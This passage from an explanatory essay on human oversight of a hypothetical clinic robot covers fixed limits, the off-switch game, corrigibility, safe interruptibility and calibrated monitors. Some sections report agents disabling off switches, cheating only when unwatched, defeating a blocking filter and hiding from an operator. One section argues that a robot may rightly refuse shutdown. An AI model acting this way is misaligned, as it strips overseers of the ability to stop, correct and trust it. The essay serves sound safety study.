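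The clinic's robot is therefore allowed to learn a new route from a hundred takeovers near the stairs, but it must not learn to ignore the 3-metre limit. The simplest way to comply is to keep the limit outside the policy, where training cannot alter it. The ban covers only hazardous changes, so staff might be allowed to widen the zone around the stairs but not to shrink it.

A remote supervisor doesn't outrank these limits either. The Regulation requires an autonomous mobile machine to perform its safety functions by itself even when a supervisor orders an action remotely.

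### When the limit is wrong

The main objection is that a wrong limit can lock out an operator who sees the situation better. In Qin and colleagues' simulation, a misplaced forbidden zone left an arm unable to do its job. In the clinic, slipping wheels might throw off the robot's position estimate by several metres. The filter would then compute that the robot was about to enter the staircase zone and hold it still, even though it was in a corridor, blocking a patient on a trolley. A nurse could see the mistake at a glance but could not drive the robot out of the way.

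Airline pilots make the same objection to aircraft automation. IFALPA, the international federation of their associations, holds that pilots must be able to override or disengage automated systems instantly and must retain ultimate authority over the aircraft. ALPA Japan's *Crew awareness of and authority over systems affecting flight path and energy* calls for an immediate way to undo an automatic change that is wrong or that pilots judge they must undo for safety. Pilots' associations have an interest in pilots' authority, but the argument does not depend on it. Whoever sets a limit has to predict conditions in advance and cannot see the corridor as it is on the day.

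Supporters of fixed limits can reply that an authorised person should be able to release one deliberately, with a record of who did so and why. The Machinery Regulation's rules for operating with a protective device disabled offer a model for this. The mode selector must disable every other control mode, allow hazardous functions only while someone holds a control, restrict them to reduced-risk conditions, and prevent anyone from triggering them by acting on the machine's sensors. If the maker can't meet all four conditions, the selector must activate other measures that make the area safe to work in.

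On the clinic robot, the charge nurse might enter a code and hold down a switch to move the robot under manual control at 10 centimetres per second. The policy would stay disconnected, and the limit would return as soon as the nurse released the switch. The maker would have to build this mode in advance, since staff are not allowed to improvise one.

A deliberate release is slower than the instant override that pilots want. The delay matters little if the robot is standing still in an empty corridor, but it could seriously harm a patient on the trolley who needs urgent treatment. It seems sensible to make release easier for limits that depend on maps and cameras, which are often wrong, than for a cap on gripping force, where the operator is unlikely to know better. If staff release the same limit every week, the maker should correct the limit instead of letting the release become a habit.

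### A limit that pilots can cancel

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in its F-16s since late 2014. The system compares a jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and reports that pilots can override it.

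The case for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rested on evidence about human error. According to Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force physician named Pete Mapes reviewed accident records in 2003 and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. In one later incident, a student pilot blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g, and the jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet within seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it into a climb. The system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe path.

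Shapiro lists the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Because avoiding interference ranks above preventing a crash, the system waits until the last moment to act. In testing that ended in 2010, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the 3/n approximation, that suggests a failure rate below about 0.2% in similar conditions.

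The US Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS on two more types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*, and Israel will fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that the system has also saved three F-22s.

Auto GCAS is a strong case for automatic limits but a weaker one for limits that nobody can lift. It overrides a pilot who does nothing or flies toward the ground by mistake, but a pilot can deliberately cancel it. An unconscious pilot cannot press the override, so including one does not reduce protection when the system is most needed. A conscious but disoriented pilot might cancel a necessary recovery, and the number of saves does not show how often pilots have cancelled recoveries or whether they were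 right to. Terrain is also mapped and stationary, so the jets' record supports a fixed limit around the clinic's staircase better than one around its patients, who move.

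## The view that the robot should judge whether to obey

The F-16's automatic recovery covers a danger that engineers could define in advance, but many bad instructions break no fixed limit. A nurse might send the clinic robot to the wrong ward with urgent saline, or stop it after misreading a label. On this view, the robot should estimate the person's aim and follow an instruction only if doing so is likely to serve that aim. The case for the view, and most of the case against it, comes from mathematics and small simulations, with very little evidence from working robots.

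### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot has a reason to leave its own off switch working. In the model, the robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The person knows U, but the robot knows only how probable each value is. The robot can act without waiting for the person, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximise the value to the person.

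Suppose the clinic robot could take a tray through a crowded waiting room. This is worth +10 with probability 0.6, because the tray arrives sooner, and −20 with probability 0.4, because the robot bumps into a patient. Acting at once is worth, on average,

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switching off is worth 0. A nurse who never errs would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

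Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Waiting for a person who always chooses correctly is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot information it lacks, because pressing the switch is evidence that the action would have been a mistake. If lightning triggered the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing about the action and would have no reason to leave the switch working.

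### How confidence erodes deference

Real nurses make mistakes. If the nurse decides wrongly with probability ε, in either direction, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) + 0.4 × (−20) × ε = 6 − 14ε

Waiting is better than switching off if ε is below 3/7, or about 43%. But if the robot gathers more data and the probability of a good outcome rises to 0.9, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11ε, so waiting is better only if ε is below 2/11, or about 18%. At a probability of 0.99, the threshold falls to about 2%. A robot that was certain the action was good would gain nothing by waiting, and would lose something whenever the nurse wrongly refused.

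A robot can be right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. Adult operators may also be too unreliable to defer to, since many of the corrections in *Q-OIL* were no better than the robot's own actions. Those corrections were choices between movements rather than decisions about whether to stop, but if operators made errors at a similar rate when stopping the robot, a fairly confident robot would bypass them.

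Much depends on which mistakes people make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake, and set the probability that the person allows the action at

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means a more error-prone person. With β = 5, the nurse wrongly refuses the +10 action 12% of the time but wrongly allows the −20 one only 2% of the time. Waiting is then worth 5.1 in the original example, close to the ideal of 6. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that this pattern is typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of errors. The objection seems fair for remote operators, who may do worst on exactly the hazards their camera doesn't show.

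A designer cannot solve the problem by making the robot permanently unsure. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, exaggerating a robot's uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### When the robot and the person see different things

The game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that not waiting for the person's decision can be the robot's best choice, even when the person reasons perfectly. In their example, a software assistant has code for deleting some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table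 gives the value of running the code in each.

| | Code suits version 1.0 | Code suits version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. The best they can do is refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code, the average rises to 1.75.

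A clinic robot and a nurse may each have information the other lacks, as when the robot can weigh a tray and the nurse can see round the corner. Garber and colleagues show that if the robot can communicate everything it has observed, the person can make the final decision without making the outcome worse. But they also show that limited communication, or giving the person more information, can make it optimal for the robot to wait for the person's decision less often. A better display for the operator therefore does not necessarily strengthen the operator's authority.

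### Learning what people want from their orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns a person's preferences from a series of orders. After each order, the robot updates its estimate of how much the person cares about each feature of an action, such as speed or the risk of a spill. It then takes the action that scores best on that estimate, even if the person ordered a different one.

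If the robot's model is right and the person sometimes makes mistakes, the ideal version of this robot does better on average than one that obeys every order. Any advantage must come from disobeying, since a robot that always obeys does exactly as well as the orders it receives. In the long run, the learning robot follows an order only when that order is the best one.

The conclusion can reverse if the model lacks a feature that matters to the person. Suppose the clinic robot can choose between a two-minute route past the stairs, a four-minute route by the lift and a seven-minute loop, and its model includes only time. The stairs are best if people prefer fast deliveries and the loop is best if they prefer slow ones, so no preference about time alone makes the lift best. The robot will therefore never take the lift, however often the nurse orders it to. Adding "liquid near the stairs" to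 the model would let it account for the order.

In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more and still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward a more complex model. They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders, for example, and checks whether its model can account for them. If it can't, the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should for now "err on the side of obedience."

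Even with a good model and a person who makes no mistakes, the robot can remain unsure of the person's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that this can happen after one action if that action is also the best one for a different goal. A nurse who sends the robot to the lift may want to keep liquids off the stairs or to keep the corridor clear for a trolley. If the lift is the only best choice for both goals, the order doesn't help the robot tell which one the nurse has, and it may choose the wrong route when the next load is gloves rather than liquids.

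### What happens when the robot's model is wrong

An off switch matters most when something else has failed, and the failure may be in the model the robot uses to judge the order. Carey (2017) makes this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* with a simple game. A safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. One robot in ten has a sign error in its software and values the −50 outcome at +54. That robot always values the risky action above the safe one, so no order can change its choice. The resulting loss averages 0.1 × 0.5 × 50 = 2.5 per game, more than the maximum possible gain of 2.

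Adding a shutdown order doesn't help if the faulty robot evaluates that order with the same faulty model. If the designer hard-codes the robot to shut down on command, the person can ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that starts the risky one, which raises the average result to 0.9. But if the robot can take a path that avoids the place where the shutdown order works, a faulty robot takes it and the losses return.

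Carey also shows how the trial period could fail. Suppose the robot's software treats "stop" and "slow down" as the same action and always carries it out by slowing down. Its model would predict the nurse's orders perfectly, so the robot would pass the check, but it would never stop when told to.

Carey prefers a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and still works when the rest of the system contains large errors. It resembles the separate stop circuit on industrial robots, and it lets the robot use judgement elsewhere. A clinic robot could refuse an order to start carrying saline past the stairs and still be unable to refuse an order to stop. Letting it judge whether to start seems much safer than letting it judge whether to stop, since a wrong refusal to start usually causes only a delay.

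### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) require more than a working shutdown button. They call a system *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it or turn it off. It must also not deceive its programmers, should repair its safety measures or report that they have broken, and must ensure that any new systems it builds are correctable too.

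They had already argued that uncertainty about what people want does not make a system accept correction. A system built to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would be willing to learn which. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain only about how to maximise satisfaction, not about whether that is the right goal.

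Another idea is to reward the system for shutting down. If the reward is too small, the system gains by keeping people from the button, and if it is too large, the system gains by getting someone to press it. *Utility indifference* sets the reward so that both outcomes are worth the same to the system. Soares and colleagues found that such a system would not give up even the slightest reward to make sure that machinery it controls also stops when the button is pressed. They also found that it may press its own button after bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so watching it is worth 5 on average. If the system builds a device that presses the button on tails, an unpressed button means heads. Because the system calculates as if the button will stay unpressed, building the device appears to be worth 10.

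These arguments concern systems capable enough to consider disabling a switch or misleading people. Soares and colleagues say it is straightforward to program simpler agents to shut down at the press of a button. For a robot that restocks shelves, Carey's concern about ordinary software errors is probably more pressing.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

In a rival approach, the robot does not judge the operator. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, starts with a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for fetching boxes from outside, so it should go out. But it rains half the time, and then someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going out therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

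One remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy, not as part of the task. A learning method is *safely interruptible* if it still converges, despite repeated interruptions, on the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted again.

Whether a method has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Two standard methods of reinforcement learning, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the long-run value Q of each action. In the same notation as RLIF's rule:

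Q-learning: Q(s, a) moves toward r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: Q(s, a) moves toward r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation, s′, whereas Sarsa uses the action the robot actually executes there, even if an operator forced it.

Suppose that once the clinic robot reaches the landing, passing the stairs is worth 10 and being turned back is worth 4, and the nurse nearly always turns it back. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, Q-learning values heading for the landing at 9, and Sarsa values it at a little over 3.6. If the lift route is worth 6, the robot trained with Sarsa takes the lift. The robot trained with Q-learning heads for the stairs every day, and the nurse nearly always turns it back.

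Safe interruptibility removes the robot's reason to evade the nurse, but it also stops the robot learning from the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already specified the right reward. In the clinic, that reward would have to account for the danger of carrying liquids past the stairs.

The proof covers Q-learning and a modified form of Sarsa that substitutes the action the policy would have chosen, but not ordinary Sarsa. It requires a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, as well as bounded rewards and suitable learning rates. The robot must also keep trying every action in every situation indefinitely, so it must sometimes ignore an interruption, though the probability that it complies rises toward 1. For example, the proof's conditions are met if this probability is 1 − 1/log t after t steps. After a million steps, the robot would still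 ignore about 7% of interruptions.

No clinic would accept such a stop, or let a robot repeatedly try to drive off the stairs. A hardware stop that works every time therefore falls outside the proof, though a robot wouldn't necessarily learn to evade it. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a version of the result for an idealised agent in a very broad class of environments, so being very good at learning doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption.

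### Which algorithms disabled the switch

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested four learning methods in small grid worlds adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In one world, a supervisor might halt the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then became random.

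| Method | What it learns from | Disabled the switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The next action its policy would choose | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The next action actually executed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Total reward only | Yes | No |

The methods that left the switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored anything that changed their actions, including the whisky's effects. A robot trained this way might be easy to interrupt but fail to protect its motors from damage.

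In a third test, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it do the real task, and stopped it if the simulation showed cheating. In all 100 training runs, agents trained with evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation and cheat in the real task. Agents trained with Q-learning tried to cheat in both, and the supervisor caught them. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning result preferable because it exposes the flaw in the reward.

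These results do not apply directly to all modern robots. Policies trained only to copy demonstrations have no reward that an override could reduce. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly toward higher reward, as not safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

### When interventions count as penalties

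*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) penalises every intervention, deliberately doing the opposite of safe interruptibility. A real robot arm trained this way fitted a peg into a tight hole in 100% of attempts after six rounds of practice totalling 20 minutes. It unfolded a cloth in 95% of attempts after seven rounds.

The method works when interventions follow mistakes. On a simulated pen-turning task, policies scored 78 on average when a simulated expert stepped in mostly after poor actions, and 35 when it stepped in at random. However, the training signal is the same whether the robot made no mistake or made one that nobody noticed.

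Suppose the clinic's robot earns an extra 0.3 for a forbidden shortcut and loses 1 if the nurse intervenes. The nurse catches the robot 80% of the time when it is in view of the camera, so the shortcut is worth 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 there. When the robot is behind a row of shelves, the nurse catches it only 10% of the time, so the shortcut is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2. Obeying the rule is worth 0, so the policy with the highest reward takes the shortcut behind the shelves. Q-learning does not prevent this, because the penalty makes avoiding the nurse part of the task.

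That incentive follows from the arithmetic, and there is some evidence that learning systems act on similar incentives. The simulated lunar lander avoided being stopped by never landing, and the grid-world agents disabled their switches. In *Trial without Error* (2017), people blocked a game-playing agent's catastrophic actions. According to Langlois and Everitt, the agent learned to defeat a trained filter that blocked its actions.

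All of this evidence comes from simulations and games, so the claim that a physical robot would learn to hide from its operator or disable a stop is an inference. Luo and colleagues report success rates on their real arm but no test for evasion. A robot can learn only what it can try in practice, so one that can't reach the button or move the camera can't learn to tamper with them. But a robot could learn to hide behind shelves without understanding the nurse, if hiding there happened to be rewarded in enough practice runs.

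A developer can weaken the incentive by penalising confirmed mistakes, whether or not anyone intervened. In the shortcut example, suppose a reviewer checks a random quarter of the deliveries that nobody stopped and always recognises the shortcut. The chance of a penalty for taking the shortcut behind the shelves then rises from 10% to about 33%, and the robot no longer gains by taking it.

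## When a robot should be forced to hand a decision to a person

In the off-switch game, a robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting for a person. A designer who wants it to wait anyway has to force it to halt and call someone. Deciding when it should call is the hard part, because if the clinic robot calls too rarely, it makes mistakes a nurse could have prevented, and if it calls too often, it saves nobody any work.

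### Who starts the handover

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, distinguishes two kinds of handover. In *human-gated* handover, a person watches the robot and decides when to take over. In *robot-gated* handover, a program decides when to call the person, who still supplies the correction.

A person watching a robot can notice things nobody programmed it to monitor, such as a child climbing onto its base. They can also catch a policy that is confidently wrong, which a monitor that relies on the policy's own confidence will miss. The main objection to using a watcher is the labour involved. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue that constant watching is a heavy burden and becomes impractical when a few people supervise many robots. They add that people can find it hard to tell when a robot needs help.

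A program that decides when to call a person also makes mistakes. *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan) compares two such programs in a driving simulator. One calls a person when the policy is uncertain, and it was unlikely to call at a moment when the car was pointing the wrong way. Xue and colleagues explain that the policy's estimated uncertainty about a dangerous place can drop after it has been there a few times. The other program imitates people's past interventions, and it was likely to call at a safe moment, probably because people had been overcautious near hazards.

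Their remedy is to let the program call for help and have people rate each call, which gives them more time to think than a live intervention does. But people rate only the calls the program makes. If it doesn't call while the clinic robot rolls toward the stairs, nobody is watching to mark the missed call as a mistake. A clinic therefore has good reason to use both arrangements, so that the robot calls for help and anyone nearby can still stop it.

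### What should set off a call

| Trigger | The robot calls when | Clinic example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The next act is forbidden or hard to undo | It is about to hand over a controlled drug | Covers only the cases someone listed |
| Novelty | The scene looks unlike its training data | A new ward has glass doors | Familiar places can be dangerous too |
| Predicted failure | A monitor expects the task to fail | A tray is slipping in the gripper | False alarms |
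| Ambiguity | Several actions fit the instruction | Two wards have ordered saline | The robot may be confidently wrong |
| Lost contact | The operator's signal stops arriving | The wireless link drops in the lift | There is nobody to ask |

Fixed rules and lost-contact timers have a big advantage over the other three, because they don't require the robot to estimate its own competence. They suit irreversible acts, such as dispensing a drug. Fixed rules can also detect a lack of progress. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule for exploring robots, in which the robot calls for help when it has moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. In a clinic, a robot following this rule would call a nurse unnecessarily whenever it waited that long for the lift.

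Jiang and colleagues replace this rule with a learned one, under which the robot calls a person only when help is likely to be useful. They trained it on 134 simulated missions, and report that it improved exploration and reduced unnecessary alerts in simulation and in a study with a physical robot. Expected usefulness seems a sensible test for when a robot should request assistance, but a poor one for when it should request permission. Training counts a call as useful if the robot explores more ground afterwards, and penalises it if the person steps in and no progress follows. When a nurse turns the clinic robot back from the stairs, the robot explores no new ground, so a robot trained this way could learn not to call there.

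In 2021, Hoque and colleagues had a robot call for help if the scene was too novel or its chance of success was too low. To measure novelty, they trained several versions of the policy on different samples of the data and checked how much their proposed actions disagreed. This measure misses familiar situations where a small error causes failure, such as placing an object on a shelf without knocking over the ones beside it, so they also trained a model to estimate the robot's chance of reaching its goal from its current position. The robot took control back only under stricter conditions, so that control did not keep switching back and forth.

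The supervisor sets a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the software chooses both thresholds so that 1% of past situations exceed each. Since exceeding either threshold triggers a call for help, the robot could call for help in up to 2% of such situations. The budget also caps calls regardless of how much help the robot needs, so if 5% of its situations are dangerous, a 1% budget leaves most of them to the policy.

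Hoque and colleagues tested the method with ten people, who each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. The robots performed 80% better than with the next best method, and the people did 58% better on their own task. They also switched between tasks less often and reported less mental load and frustration. The study was useful early evidence that well-timed requests for help free people to do other work, but the sample was small and robots have changed a great deal since.

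Newer monitors mostly try to reduce false alarms. The one in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only if the camera images and the proposed actions both look unusual. It caught 91% of failures, while a more sensitive variant caught all of them but raised false alarms very often. Because most runs succeed, even a low rate of false alarms can produce as many mistaken alarms as justified ones.

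Published detection rates can also make a monitor look better than it is. A failing robot often keeps trying until time runs out, so an alarm based only on elapsed time can catch many failures without detecting anything wrong in the robot's behaviour. *EgoOddball* (2026) audits how much of monitors' scores comes from elapsed time. A clinic should ask how early the warnings came as well as how many failures the monitor caught.

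### How conformal prediction decides when to ask

The mathematics is simplest for ambiguity. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, the shortlist method mentioned earlier, for robots that plan with a language model. The model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then proposes four next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence. These confidences may be badly wrong, so KnowNo calibrates its shortlist with *conformal prediction*.

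Suppose the clinic has 19 past cases with known answers and accepts a shortlist that omits the correct option 10% of the time. For each case, it computes

score = 1 − confidence in the correct option

so a high score means the model did badly. With n cases and an error target ε, the clinic sorts the scores and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18, the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

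A nurse tells the robot to take saline to "the ward". The model assigns a confidence of 0.55 to the east ward, 0.35 to the west ward and 0.10 to the day clinic. Two options reach the 0.30 threshold, so the robot asks which one the nurse meant. If the confidences had been 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the robot would have set off without asking.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when all the scores are sorted. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the 18 smallest, in which case the correct option is on the shortlist.

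This argument does not require the model's confidences to be accurate. A worse model produces longer shortlists, so the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues used a weaker language model for a set of kitchen tasks, the rate of requests rose from 67% to 86%, and the robot still met its target for choosing the right plan. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) likewise warns that poor scores make a robot ask for help too often.

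### What the 90% means

The guarantee is an average over new cases and over all the sets of 19 past cases that the clinic might have collected, so it may not hold for the set the clinic did collect. By a standard formula, there is a 42% chance that the cut-off from that set covers fewer than 90% of new cases, and an 8% chance that it covers fewer than 80%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and tightened the cut-off so that, with 99% confidence, the cut-off from that set would meet their target. Labelling the cases took them one and a half to four hours.

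Lower target error rates require more data. For an error rate of 1%, the formula requires the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every option and always ask a person. The robot needs at least 99 past cases before it can act on its own with a 1% target.

Like DAgger's bound, the guarantee averages over all kinds of instruction. If 5% of instructions involve liquids, the shortlist could omit the right route for every one of those and still meet a 10% error target. A prohibition such as the staircase rule therefore needs its own fixed trigger for handing the decision to a person.

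The guarantee fails if new cases stop resembling the old ones. Suppose the clinic opens a wing with unfamiliar room names, and the wing soon accounts for a quarter of all instructions. If the shortlist includes the correct option for only 60% of those instructions, overall coverage falls to 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 60% = 82.5%. The method would not detect this drop. When a shortlist in the new wing contains only one option and that option is wrong, the robot goes to the wrong room without asking.

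Finally, the guarantee covers only the choice of plan. In the kitchen experiment, where the target was 85%, the robot chose an acceptable plan in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a good plan. The method also assumes that the person's answer is correct.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each past task by its worst step, so that the guarantee covers the whole sequence. A robot arm that used this method to sort toy food completed 74% of its tasks, close to the target of 75%. An arm that never asked a person for help completed 38%. But the arm using the method asked for help in 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials.

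### Later methods for policies that output movements

In later work such as *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), the shortlist contains the objects a person might mean, and the robot checks them with the person until it finds the right one. A policy such as π0.5 does not produce a list of options, so there are no shortlisted options to count.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues avoid this problem in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) by training a small network to predict how far the policy's next movements will differ from an expert's. The robot acts if the predicted difference is below a threshold and otherwise asks a person. To choose the threshold, they run complete tasks at each candidate threshold and count the failures.

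Suppose the clinic can accept a 20% failure rate, and one setting fails in 12 of 100 trial tasks. A setting with a true failure rate of 20% would do that well only about 2.5% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 20%. But if someone tries ten settings, an unacceptable one is more likely to pass by luck. To keep the overall risk of a wrong choice at 5%, each setting must pass a test at the 0.5% level, which allows no more than nine failures in 100 tasks.

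This method met its target in 11 of 12 simulated settings, and the robots asked for help in 21% to 49% of steps on average, depending on the policy. With one policy, asking equally often but at random moments lowered the success rate by 6.5 percentage points, so the timing of the requests mattered. But the target success rates were only 35% to 80%. The "expert" was also another trained policy that answered instantly, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would work with people.

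The robot also stores the expert's corrections and looks up similar ones later. Each batch of corrections changes its behaviour and makes the old threshold for asking unreliable, so Liu and colleagues recalibrate on fresh trial tasks after every update. A clinic that adds pins or retrains the robot's policy should do the same, because the old threshold may be wrong even if the building hasn't changed.

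### Why checking repeatedly breaks an ordinary threshold

A monitor may check for problems hundreds of times per task while the robot moves. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Successive checks are usually correlated, so the real figure will be lower, but it can't be calculated from the 1% rate alone.

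One solution is to calibrate the monitor on whole runs. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) sets its threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on successful runs, and requires three consecutive frames above that threshold before raising an alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a single warning anywhere in a successful run as a false alarm, which is the right way to score a monitor that halts the robot. This calibration needs recordings of successful runs in similar conditions.

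A *sequential test* instead limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the monitor checks. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that the limit holds even if the data determine when the test stops. Statisticians call such tests *anytime-valid*.

### An anytime-valid monitor

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a learned safety measure. Its barrier B is a number that is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the robot is outside its safe region. If B never rises on average from one moment to the next, a robot that starts at B = 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of ever leaving that region. But a network learned B from data, so this condition may be false, or become false when the robot or its surroundings change. The monitor tests the condition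 while the robot works.

It does so by placing imaginary bets that B will rise. The monitor starts with evidence M = 1 and updates it at every step:

M_new = M·(1 + λ·δ)

Here δ is the latest change in B, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor must set before δ is known. If λ is 2, the evidence grows by 20% when B rises by 0.1 and shrinks by 20% when B falls by 0.1. The monitor caps λ at 1/B so that M can't become negative.

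If B doesn't rise on average, these bets are fair at best, so no betting strategy makes money on average. A gambler who starts with £1 in such a game has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching £10, no matter how often they check their winnings. The monitor therefore raises the alarm when M reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm in one run. For α = 10%, the threshold is 10.

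The size of the bets affects how quickly the monitor detects a problem. If λ always equals 1/B, then M is B's current value divided by its starting value. Cao and colleagues use an adaptive rule that bets more when B has been rising steadily and stops betting when B has been falling. The rule also gives less weight to older changes, so that an early fall does not hide a recent rise.

Both rules were tested with α = 5% on simulated systems, each run 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting points. Where the barrier condition was true, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting point was 0.9% with the adaptive rule and 4.8% with the simple one. In two systems where the condition was false, the adaptive rule raised alarms in more than 5% of runs from about 80% of starting points. The simple rule did so from 18% of starting points in one system and 24% in the other.

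An engineer can also vary the monitor's threshold over the course of a run. If the threshold starts higher, the monitor needs stronger evidence to raise an early alarm, and the original limit on false alarms still holds. Starting with a lower threshold allows earlier alarms but weakens that guarantee.

Cao and colleagues then used the alarm to trigger a protective stop, which sets the motion command to zero and locks the arm's brakes. The arm used the π0.5 policy for three tasks, which were opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a bottle on a rack. They introduced six faults, such as reversing the arm's horizontal commands or pushing its hand with a constant force. In the table, a run is unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace, and the false-alarm limit is the mathematically guaranteed limit over 300 steps.

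| Monitor | Limit on false alarms per run | Unsafe runs out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | – | 83 |
| Patient | 10% | 65 |
| Constant threshold | 10% | 40 |
| Impatient | 27% | 19 |

The stop clearly helped, but the best result came from the setting with the weakest guarantee. None of the fault-free runs raised an alarm, so the actual false-alarm rate may be far below 27%. In some of the runs that stayed unsafe, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up, so a monitor that waits for evidence can't replace a fixed limit on fast movements.

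The monitor also tests whether the barrier is still trustworthy, rather than predicting accidents. It raised alarms in 137 of the faulty runs, although only 83 would have left the workspace. The robot completed 10 of the 180 tasks with the stop and 12 without it, so someone still has to take over or repair the policy.

The false-alarm limit applies to each run separately. If the clinic makes 100 deliveries a day and wants at most a 10% chance of any false alarm that day, α has to be 0.1% per delivery. The evidence must then reach 1,000 before the robot stops, so the robot will take longer to detect real problems.

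### How many people the calls need

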